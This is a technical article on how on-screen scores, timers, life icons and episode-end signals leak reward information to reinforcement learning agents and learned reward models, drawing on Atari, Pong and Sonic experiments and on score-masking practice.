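# Score displays, timers and episode boundaries as leaked reward signals in reinforcement learning

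## How reward and episode boundaries reach a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a numerical signal. The designer picks a reward that should rise only when the agent does the task well, but the same information often reaches the learner by other routes. A game screen may show the points so far, the lives left and a clock, and the training software sends a signal when an attempt is over. An agent can learn to act on these signals instead of doing the task, and a network trained to predict reward can learn to rely on them too. The opposite problem occurs when the agent cannot see a time limit, because two situations can look the same even though one has a thousand steps left and the other has two.

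### The loop in one arcade game

In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. The screen shows the score, the submarines in reserve and an air gauge.

At each time step the emulator, the software that imitates the console, holds a complete state, which includes the position and speed of every object, the score, the lives and the air. The agent receives only an observation, here the screen image, and responds with an action, such as moving left or firing. The emulator then moves to a new state and returns a new image and a reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the reward equal to the change in the game score. Its system, the deep Q-network or DQN, was the first deep learning model to learn control directly from such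 images. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a table or network that gives each action a probability.

Play is divided into episodes, each of which starts when the software resets the game and ends at a natural endpoint, often the loss of the last life. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note that an agent is usually measured by its score, which is the sum of the rewards in the episode, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of the platform used for most Atari research.

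The learning algorithm uses the reward and the end-of-episode signal to adjust the policy. The trained policy needs only the images as input. A signal in the episode structure therefore influences the agent during learning, but a signal in the images can keep influencing its actions long after training.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for such environments, describes the loop as a set of functions. A transition function T(s, a) produces the next state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) computes the reward from the old state, the action and the new state. An observation function O(s′) produces what the agent sees. This scheme allows R and O to use the same information. In Seaquest, both use the score in the emulator's memory. R subtracts the old score from the new one, and O draws the new score on the screen. DQN also stacks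 the last four frames into one observation, so the observation can contain both the old score and the new one, and subtracting one from the other gives the reward.

### Return, value and the one-step target

An agent that cared only for the next reward would never surface for air. What it should maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

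The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Surfacing may earn no immediate reward but still lead to a high-value state, because the game continues.

The return from now is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Most learning algorithms exploit this. They do not wait for the whole episode to play out; they nudge their estimate of v(s) towards a one-step target,

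y = r + γv(s′),

where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping. DQN does the same with values for pairs of states and actions, and takes the best action available in s′.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the true end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. The value of that state is therefore zero, and the target is just y = r. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the estimated value of the next state is 20. The target is 20.8 if play continues and 1 if the episode has truly ended, so a wrong label changes the target by 19.8. The error then spreads to earlier states, because their estimates bootstrap from this one.

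Using this target also assumes that s′ holds enough information to predict what follows. A state has the Markov property when it includes everything about the past that affects the future. A single Seaquest frame lacks this property because it shows where a torpedo is but not which way it is travelling. The task is then partially observable, and different emulator states can produce the same image, which is called state aliasing. The learner has only one estimate for the shared image, so if half the visits lead to a return of 10 and half to 0, the estimate settles near 5, which is wrong in both cases. Stacking frames restores the direction of motion but does not show how many steps remain before an outside limit stops the game. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) traces conflicting value updates to this missing information.

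### Termination, truncation and the "done" flag

Episodes end in one of two ways, and the target y depends on which. Termination is part of the task itself, as when the last submarine sinks, the robot falls over or the agent reaches the goal. No further reward is possible, so y = r. Truncation is imposed from outside the task, usually by a step limit. The task could have continued, so the algorithm should still bootstrap, with y = r + γv(s′).

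Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should consider only those laps, and it does not matter if the car crosses the line on a course that would wreck it a second later. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it gives up a little time on the last lap to stay on the road.

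A time limit can cause either termination or truncation. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly one minute, running out of time counts as termination. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, adds that the agent's observation must in that case include the time remaining. If the limit exists only because a simulation cannot run forever, running out of time counts as truncation. The guide also counts it as truncation when an episode is stopped because a robot has left the permitted area.

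For years the standard software blurred all this. In OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, each step returned an observation, a reward, a flag named "done" and a dictionary of side information named "info". The flag could be true because the agent had solved the task, because time was up, or because the physics simulation had broken down. The cause was in the side information, where few programmers looked. Typical code computed

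y = r + γ(1 − done)v(s′),

which wipes out the future at every time limit. The correct line has "terminated" where this one has "done". According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the maintainers checked the top four web tutorials on DQN in July 2022 and found that one of them handled the two cases properly. From version 0.26, Gym returned two separate flags. The maintainers had considered a single flag with more possible values and turned it down, on the ground that old code would have gone on running without an error and nobody would have noticed the fault. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still warns that most code from before 2022 merges the two. Newer tools tend to separate them from the start: *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast graphics-processor routines for reinforcement learning, uses a successor value of zero at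 a termination and asks for a continuation value at a truncation.

Atari research sometimes also treats the loss of a life as an episode boundary. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a research framework from Google, contrasts two conventions, "Game Over" and "Life Loss". Under Game Over, an episode lasts until the player finishes the game or runs out of lives. Under Life Loss, the learning algorithm also records an artificial episode end each time the player loses a life, although the game continues. To do this, the algorithm needs a life-loss flag from the emulator, which is separate from the icons on the screen. Losing a submarine may not lower the score, but the episode end penalizes it anyway by reducing the one-step target from r + γv(s′) to r, which excludes all later reward.

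### What leaks, and through which channel

A leaked reward signal is any part of the observation or episode structure that lets a learner tell what the reward is, or when it comes, without doing or understanding the task. Terms for this vary. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) uses the term "reward leakage", while the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human preferences, uses "information leak" and "side-channel". Both mainly discuss episode ends, but the same mechanism applies equally to screen displays.

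| Channel | Where it appears | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Score display | Observation | Total reward so far in the episode |
| Change in the score digits | Successive frames of the observation | A reward event |
| Life icons | Observation | Lives left; a missing icon marks a loss |
| Life-loss signal | Learning algorithm | The step at which a life was lost |
| Clock or countdown | Observation | Time elapsed or remaining, and so when events are due if play repeats itself |
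| Episode end | Learning algorithm, or the length of a recording | When success or failure came |
| Side information | Learning algorithm | Whether time ran out; in some environments, whether the agent succeeded |

The score display matches the reward exactly only if the algorithm uses raw points. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so the digits no longer gave the size of the reward, though a change in them still showed that a reward had occurred.

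In a predictable game, a clock is informative even though it carries no reward itself. Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari platform was fully deterministic, meaning that every game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. The time alone then identifies the situation, and an agent can do well with an open-loop policy, a memorised sequence of actions that ignores the screen.

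The end of an episode is the least visible way for reward information to reach the agent. In Dsouza's example, an agent must walk to a goal on a grid, and the episode stops when it arrives or after a maximum number of steps. A short episode therefore means success, even if no reward is reported. According to the imitation documentation, this happens because people design termination conditions by hand for each environment and build in their own idea of success or failure.

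Some gauges are part of the task rather than leaked reward signals. The air supply in Seaquest is a countdown, but it measures something in the game that the player has to manage, and an agent that ignored it would run out of air. It is not always this easy to tell whether a display belongs to the task or only reports on it.

### Three settings

How much a leak matters depends on what the learner already has and on what its designers want from it.

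Researchers often want a policy that works on levels it did not see in training. They give the algorithm the true reward on a set of training levels, then test the policy on other levels without further learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the expected return on the training levels minus the expected return on the test levels. A score display leaks nothing new in this setting, because the algorithm already receives the reward, but the policy can use the digits to identify where it is in a level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an observation as a combination of features that mean the same on every level, such as the avatar and the monsters, and features that vary between levels and are no use on new ones. A policy can earn full reward in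 training from either kind, but only the stable features help on a new level. Their example is a policy for the game Sonic the Hedgehog that relied on the scoreboard and timer. Such reliance may do no harm if the agent will only ever replay its training levels.

Other learners have no access to the reward and must infer it. People often cannot write down a formula for what they want, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They fitted a reward model, a network that predicts reward from observations, to those choices and trained the agent on its predictions. Researchers often test such methods on a game with a known score, which they withhold from the learner. If the score is displayed on the screen, the reward model can simply use the display to predict reward, which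 defeats the test. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, compare this kind of error to a program that watches a human driver and learns to reward braking when the brake light on the dashboard is on. The light accompanies the braking but is not the reason for it. A reward model that detects changing digits can be accurate in the game but useless for a task with no scoreboard, and nearly all tasks for which people would want a reward model have none.

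Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that are time-limited by nature from tasks in which the limit is only a convenience for training. In a time-limited task, the remaining time is part of the state, and an agent that can't observe it suffers from state aliasing. Including a countdown in the agent's input makes the agent "time-aware" and removes this problem for value estimation. But if a policy must cope with new levels, the same countdown may lead it to learn to jump at a fixed time, such as second twelve.

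Whether the end-of-episode signal is a leak also depends on the learner. A value estimator needs the signal, correctly labelled, to compute correct targets. But the same label leaks information to a learner that is supposed to infer the reward from human judgements alone, so Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments.

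## Score displays as markers of progress for a policy

A policy trained on the true reward can still learn to use the displayed score, because any feature of the image that predicts the right action can help it choose. In a game that unfolds in much the same way every time, a mapping from scores to actions is enough. Digits in a fixed corner may also be easier for a network to detect than a small enemy that can appear anywhere.

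### A ten-step level

Suppose a runner has ten steps to cover ten squares. Running on flat ground moves it forward one square, and so does jumping at a hurdle. Running into a hurdle or jumping on flat ground leaves it where it is. Each square gained earns one point, and the screen shows the total. On the training level the runner meets hurdles when the counter reads 3 and 7, so this table is perfect:

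| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | run | run | run | jump | run | run | run | jump | run | run |

A second policy could use the same table with the step number in place of the score, and a third could ignore both and jump whenever it sees a hurdle. On the training level all three take the same ten actions and earn ten points, so the reward there gives no reason to prefer one over another. They come apart when something changes:

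| Change | Looks at hurdles | Uses the score | Uses the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second hurdle moves from 7 to 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Runner starts two squares in, counter at 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Runner stands idle for the first step | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Game repeats "run" once at the first hurdle | 9 | 9 | 6 |

If one hurdle is moved, the score-based policy never gets past it. The counter stays at 5, for which the table lists "run", so the runner pushes against the hurdle until time runs out. The clock-based policy loses two steps, then clears the hurdle at its next scheduled jump.

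If a random start places the runner further along with the counter at zero, the score no longer matches the runner's square, and the score-based policy fails at the first hurdle. When the random start only delays the runner, the score still matches and the policy loses only the time spent waiting.

Random action repeats, which many Atari experiments call "sticky actions", work like the wait. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. Such repeats disrupt a policy that follows the clock. In the ten-step level, they don't particularly harm a policy that follows the score, because it tries the jump again. They do more harm to a score-based policy in a game with moving enemies, because after a delay the enemies are in different positions at the same score. Still, a method that prevents a policy from relying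 on memorised timing will not always prevent it from relying on a progress counter.

### A counter added to Pong

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether an agent can choose its actions by reading a counter. They took a deterministic version of the Atari game Pong, reset it after the first point, and drew a progress bar above the field that counted frames. They also computed synthetic "distraction" images from the game state and placed them beside the game, and they could swap these images for others at test time. Four agents each saw a different part of this screen.

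The researchers then changed one thing at a time. For new starts, they let the game run for a random number of idle steps without advancing the bar, so the bar no longer matched the ball's position. For new distractions, they replaced the synthetic images. They measured regret on a scale with a maximum of 1. Regret is the return an agent missed compared with an agent trained under the test conditions or, in the training column, compared with the best possible return.

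| What the agent sees | Training | New starts | New distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| All but the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Game field only | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Counter only | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent that saw only the counter played almost perfectly in training and lost nearly everything on new starts. The whole-screen agent's result is more informative because that agent could see the ball and both paddles but still missed about two thirds of the available return on new starts. Hiding the counter removed the problem.

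Hüyük and colleagues also located the fault within the network. They recovered 0.652 of the 0.655 by keeping the layers that process the image and retraining only the layers that choose actions. The image layers had therefore kept the information about the ball, but the action layers had not learned to use it properly.

The counter-only agent did well when the distractions changed because it never saw them. The same cue can be useless under other kinds of change. The setting also suits the counter, since play is fully deterministic and lasts for a single point.

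### The scoreboard and timer in Sonic

The best-known evidence from a commercial game comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, where the player runs and jumps through long scrolling levels. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts. Every episode on a level starts from the same saved state and ends when the player finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play.

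The agent earns reward for horizontal progress, totaling 9,000 by the end of a level regardless of its length, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. The on-screen score does not affect this reward.

Song and colleagues trained policies on the 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then ran them on the 11 test levels without further training. They first drew saliency maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer panel in the top-left corner, as well as clouds and other background objects. Like the scoreboard and timer, clouds indicate progress, because the background in this kind of game slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

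A saliency map alone is weak evidence that a policy uses the score display. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) includes a related kind of map for an agent playing Beam Rider, which highlighted the area around the icons for unused torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that did not fire one. A more direct test is to edit the score digits and see whether the agent's actions change, as researchers have done in the Atari game Amidar.

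In one of two further experiments, Song and colleagues showed the agent only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of about 5,000. This was close to the result for a policy that Nichol and colleagues trained on the full screen, which averaged 5,084 on the training levels.

It is not obvious how the panel lets a policy reach 5,000. All 47 levels share one timer, and twelve seconds in, the right move may be a jump in one level and a retreat in another. Simply running right probably does not explain the score either. Nichol and colleagues wrote a script that ignores the screen, runs right with occasional jumps, and replays its most successful action sequences. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, which beat the 1,489 of a standard learning algorithm that started from scratch but is far below 5,000. Song and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that the combination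 of points and time soon differs between levels, so the panel identifies the level as well as the moment.

In the other experiment they covered the panel with a black rectangle during training and left the rest of the image unchanged. They did this with two image-processing networks, the small NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA.

| Network | Test reward, panel visible | Test reward, panel covered | Gain |
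|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 |

The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations. The paper does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how precise the averages are. But both networks improved by similar amounts, as we would expect if the panel did some harm.

The harm from the score panel is small compared with the whole failure to generalise. Reward fell from 5,000 in training to little more than 1,000 on new levels, and covering the panel recovered only 2 or 3 percent of the difference. The comparison is rough because the test runs began from several positions within each level. The policies may have switched to using the clouds once the panel was gone, or they may have memorised the layouts. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* also reports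 that agents trained on the Sonic benchmark did very well on the training levels but poorly on the test levels without fine-tuning.

The panel combines score and time, and nobody covered only one of them, so the timer could account for the whole effect. In that case, the Sonic agent would resemble policies that receive only the time step. The reward was also horizontal progress, which the digits never displayed. The Sonic agent therefore used a display to tell where it was, but this is not evidence that a policy reads its own reward off the screen.

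Song and colleagues also do not mention whether they kept the randomness that Nichol and colleagues require, in which each new action starts one frame late with probability 0.25. One frame is a sixtieth of a second, so the delays would make a memorised routine less precise but have little effect on how closely the timer matches the place in the level.

### Why training leaves the dependence in place

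Song and colleagues write the observation on level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the underlying state, f extracts the features that mean the same on every level, g_θ produces the features specific to level θ, and h combines the two into one image. The scheme fits a scoreboard only loosely, because the digits look the same on every level while the action that goes with a given reading changes. The scheme also keeps the game's rules and layout fixed and varies only its appearance, whereas Sonic levels differ in layout too.

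A linear control problem shows why a policy can end up depending on g. The state is a single number s. The agent chooses an action a, which the system adds to the state, and the cost is ½(s + a)², so the best action is a = −s. On the training level, the agent sees f and g, which both equal s, and its policy is a weighted sum, a = k₁f + k₂g.

Any weights with k₁ + k₂ = −1 bring the cost to zero. The pair (−1, 0) uses only f, (0, −1) uses only g, and infinitely many other pairs use both. On a new level where g = −s, the pair (−1, 0) still cancels the state, but (0, −1) produces a = s and doubles it.

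Gradient descent, the usual training method, does not reliably lead to the first pair. It changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the cost with respect to that weight. Both slopes are (1 + k₁ + k₂)s², so the two weights always move by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. From a start at (0, 0), training ends at (−½, −½), with half the weight on the spurious feature. From a random start at (0.3, −0.3), it ends at (−0.2, −0.8), which is worse. More training on the same level does not help, because the cost is already zero.

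Song and colleagues prove a general version for one-step problems with many state variables. With m training levels whose level-specific features do not overlap, gradient descent from zero puts m/(m + 1) of the correct weight on the invariant features and 1/(m + 1) on those of each training level. The invariant share rises from one half with one level to ten elevenths with ten. If the level-specific features far outnumber the state variables, the cost on new levels is about 1/(m + 1)² of the cost of taking no action, which is a quarter for one level and less than 1 percent for ten. Random starting weights add a second error, because training never changes the part of them that has no effect on any training level.

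The formula does not apply to Sonic, where all the levels share one panel, but it does explain why more varied training can help when longer training cannot.

In a harder, multi-step version, the policy received 100 invariant numbers and 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding more linear layers narrowed the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer can.

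The choice of network also mattered. When the researchers gave image networks only the level-specific half of the input, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. A network with more parameters is therefore not necessarily more prone to this kind of memorisation.

A penalty on the first layer's weights also reduced the gap, though Song and colleagues consider this an easy success because the level-specific features always occupied the same inputs. A scoreboard also stays in one place, so a designer who suspects it can cover it or crop it out much more easily than clouds.

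### Whether Atari agents saw the score

The first DQN's input probably did not include the score in most games. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame from 210 × 160 pixels to 110 × 84, then cropped it to an 84 × 84 region that roughly covered the playing area, removing 26 of the 110 rows. The only reason they gave for cropping was that their GPU code required square images.

The 2015 *Nature* version of DQN resized the whole frame to 84 × 84, which kept the score in the input. The blog post *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games* (2016) established this from Nathan Sprague's replication code and described the choice as "a bit odd". Resizing reduces height to 40 percent, so a ten-pixel digit becomes four pixels tall. A person might struggle to read it, but a policy needs only a pattern that changes the same way every time. The 2015 version also began each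 game with a random number of idle steps, but a progress counter can still work with this kind of random start.

Later papers differ in how they prepare the screen image. Weitkamp and colleagues note that their reduction to 84 × 84 removed the visible score in most games as a side effect. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) crops its images of Breakout. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) resizes the full frame for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without cropping. All three use 84 × 84 images, so readers cannot tell from the input size alone whether the agent could see its score.

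Cropping does not prevent memorised play either. Weitkamp and colleagues trained one Pong agent for at least 40 million frames, and it scored the maximum of 21 in every one of 100 games. After the opening round it played every round the same way, hitting the ball once at an angle the opponent could not return and then retreating to the lower right corner. Another agent, trained for only 500,000 frames, followed the ball closely and averaged 14.99.

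## Score displays as shortcuts for learned reward models

An agent that receives the true reward can misuse a score display, but the reward itself stays correct. If its policy fails on a new level, further training there will still push it towards the task. A learner that has to infer the reward lacks this correction, because its policy learns to produce whatever its reward model rewards.

The displayed score is a more useful cue for a reward model than for a policy, because a policy has to learn which action to take at each score, while a reward model only has to predict when points arrive. In most Atari games, the digits on the screen change when the player earns points.

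### Matching the labels without understanding the game

The simplest way to train a reward model is to show it an observation and adjust its output towards the reward that the game gave at that step. In preference learning, the labels are choices between pairs of clips instead. Christiano and colleagues used Atari clips of 25 time steps, about 1.7 seconds of play. Their model turns predicted rewards into a probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

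P(A preferred) = exp(Σ_A r̂) / (exp(Σ_A r̂) + exp(Σ_B r̂)).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward for one step, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities match the choices.

Suppose a reward model outputs 1 whenever the score area differs between the two latest frames, and 0 otherwise. If clip A contains three scoring events and clip B contains one, the outputs sum to 3 and 1, and the model gives clip A a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If training raises the output to 3 per change, the sums become 9 and 3 and the probability rises to 0.998. The model's predictions now almost perfectly match the choices of someone who prefers the clip with more points, but the model only compares frames. It can't read numbers and has learned nothing about the submarines or fish in the game.

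Labels match the displayed score especially closely when a program supplies them. In most of the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a synthetic annotator compared clips by their true game reward. This let the researchers run many experiments without human labeling, but it also meant that the labels came from the same number that the game shows on screen.

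### Seaquest and Breakout

Michaud and colleagues trained reward models under conditions that should have favoured a good result. They recorded a skilled agent's play and trained a network to predict the true reward at each step, without noisy human judgements. The reward was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise, so the network did not have to predict how many points an event was worth.

They then blurred one small region of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring removes information about where an object is and how it moves. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball's position usually mattered most. This makes sense because a reward is due when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most consistently.

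Breakout shows a score too, but its display updates one step after the game returns the reward. Seaquest updates the display immediately. The table shows what this does to a model that only detects changes, if the score is 12 and the agent earns one point:

| | Step before | Point scored | Step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Display with Breakout's delay | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Change detector with the delay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
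| Display without a delay | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Change detector without a delay | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Breakout, the delay makes the detector miss the reward and then give a false alarm. Its total squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs 0, so training on individual steps discourages the shortcut. The same detector makes no errors in Seaquest.

The delay would probably not protect a model trained on preferences. Preference labels depend on the total reward over a whole clip, and delaying a point by one step changes that total only at the clip's edges. In a 25-step clip, a change detector would miss about one point in 25 and wrongly include one from just before the clip about as often. Michaud and colleagues did not test this case. Their Breakout result is therefore weak grounds for leaving the score visible in a preference-learning experiment.

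### Removing the score

Michaud and colleagues next ran the trained reward models on games with the score removed. The Breakout model still output 0 or 1 at the right times. The Seaquest model's output became much noisier, which confirms that it relied on the display. This is firmer evidence than the blur test because only the score display changed. Michaud and colleagues plot the predictions over time but do not give an error rate.

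They also trained new policies for 10 million steps, some on the true reward and some on the output of the reward models. All the reward models had learned with the score visible. The table gives the true return that each policy achieved:

| Game | Score on screen | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
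| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

The reward model didn't cause the drop from 1,746 to 934, because those policies received the true reward in both conditions. They lost 47 percent of their return when the score disappeared, and the corresponding loss in Breakout was 28 percent. The policies may have used the score as a marker of progress, or the losses may reflect chance variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. Michaud and colleagues give one figure per condition, without the spread or the number of runs, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

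Removing the score lowered the returns of policies trained on learned rewards by 24 percent in Seaquest and 37 percent in Breakout, even though only the Seaquest reward model's predictions had become worse. In Seaquest, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 58 percent of the return of a true-reward policy shown the same screen when the score was removed, and 41 percent when it was visible. These figures are too rough to measure how much the shortcut harms a policy. The evidence for the shortcut comes from the reward model's predictions.

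### Why a noisy reward model can still train a policy

Michaud and colleagues cautiously conclude from the Seaquest figures that a reward model can lose its main feature and still train a policy that beats random play. A policy depends on how the rewards of different actions compare, so many errors in the predicted values don't affect it. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

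A less obvious example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If Φ is bounded and the run never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state, so no choice of actions can affect it. The predicted rewards may therefore look very different from the true ones and still lead to the same behaviour. But swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the numbers only slightly and still ruin the policy.

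Michaud and colleagues found a reward model that was wrong but usable on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal placed at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner. The agent covered the goal on arrival, so the goal vanished from the image. The reward model had learned to output about 1 if no goal was visible and about 0 otherwise. The researchers confirmed this with handmade images. The model's output was near 1 when they erased the goal, although the agent had not reached it, and near 0 when they added a second goal, although the agent had reached the first.

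The researchers then trained a policy with this model on a grid with goals in both corners. The model now output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Reaching a goal was still the best option, and the policy earned almost the same return as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

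A score-change detector has the same weakness. It works as long as only scoring changes the digits, but they also change when a new game resets the score to zero. A detector that does not read numbers would count this reset as a reward.

### Masking the score

The usual countermeasure is to cover the display before the reward model sees it. Christiano and colleagues replaced the score area with a constant black background in all seven of their Atari games, because the display could in theory make the reward trivial to infer. Ibarz and colleagues did the same in nine games, and both teams also withheld the signals for lost lives and episode ends. Neither team reports results with the score left visible, so their experiments do not measure how much seeing it would have helped.

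Other methods learn from ranked demonstrations, which makes a different shortcut available. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced one such method, T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). For most of their Atari games, they recorded 12 episodes from an agent at different stages of training and ranked them from worst to best. They cut snippets from pairs of episodes and trained a network to assign more total reward to the snippet from the better episode. That snippet never started earlier in its episode than the other did, which helped the network learn rewards that rise with progress.

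With the score visible, the total alone would often be enough to identify the better snippet. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the average demonstration scored 686 and the best scored 1,332, so a network could learn to look for a fourth digit. Brown and colleagues give this as their reason for masking: they did not want the network to look only at the score and recognise, for example, how many digits it had. They masked the score and the number of lives in every game, along with several other displays. Christiano and colleagues chose a shorter list:

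| Game | Masked by Christiano and colleagues | Masked by Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Score, enemy ship count | Score, lives, enemy ship count, sector number |
| Enduro | Score, speedometer | Score, lives, lower half of the dashboard |
| Seaquest | Score | Score, lives, divers collected, oxygen meter |
| Hero | Not used | Score, lives, power level, inventory |

The differences show how much judgement is involved in choosing what to mask. The oxygen meter in Seaquest is part of the task, but it is more useful to the policy than to the reward model, since running low on air does not itself change the score. Hiding the diver count is harder to justify, because the game rewards the player for surfacing with a full group of divers, and a reward model without the count has trouble telling a full group from an incomplete one.

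Reward learning can work without the score. The T-REX policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, counting the best of three training runs per game. The policy scored 221.3 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 747.3 in Seaquest, where the best demonstration scored 600. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored zero. A later method from *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) also masks scores and lives, and it beat the best demonstration in all five games tested.

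Brown and colleagues also checked which parts of the image influenced their reward models by covering small patches with the background colour. In Seaquest, with the score masked, nearby enemies and the player's submarine mattered most, whereas Michaud and colleagues had left the score visible and found that it mattered most. The two teams also used different labels and training methods, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

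The same maps show that a mask can leave other signs of progress visible. In Enduro, a racing game, the reward model still responded to the odometer, which measures the distance driven. In Breakout, it responded mainly to the remaining bricks. The gaps in the wall record points scored, much like the digits, but a designer can't hide the bricks as they could the odometer, because breaking them is the goal of the game.

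### Practical problems with masks

The seals library, a toolkit for testing algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes a tool that masks parts of the screen. The user lists rectangles, and the tool fills them with black or another chosen colour in every observation. Users have to apply the mask themselves, and most of the library's Atari environments still show the score, according to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*.

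Fixed rectangles can also fail to hide a score that moves. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, mentions that the Atari game Berzerk moves its score around and displays different things in its place. A rectangle chosen from one screenshot could leave the score visible later in the game.

Masking the score can itself introduce a misleading cue. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents partly on human demonstrations and accidentally blanked the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agents' own frames. In the games where training relied heavily on demonstrations, this mismatch reduced the agents' scores to zero. The network had probably learned to treat the two kinds of frame as different situations, so what it learned from the demonstrations did not carry over to its own play. The researchers tried to make the agents less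 sensitive to the difference by adding noise and stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting small details, but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

### Reward tags beside the game

A robot that plays a video game through a camera has the opposite problem, because software must read the reward from the screen and pass it to the learning algorithm. Carmack's team first built a robot that played on a game console and read the score from the camera image. Carmack wrote in his notes that reading the score reliably was the trickiest part of the project. The team had several score readers and still worried that the readers would fail in public. It also dropped some games because the score was not always visible.

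*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil, Carmack and colleagues, 2026) replaced score reading with markers on the display. A small computer runs the Atari emulator and shows the game on a five-inch screen, while a robot moves an ordinary joystick. The computer draws AprilTags around the game, which are square black-and-white patterns that a camera can identify by number. Four tags at the corners help the software locate the game image from any camera angle, and two more on the right-hand side encode the reward.

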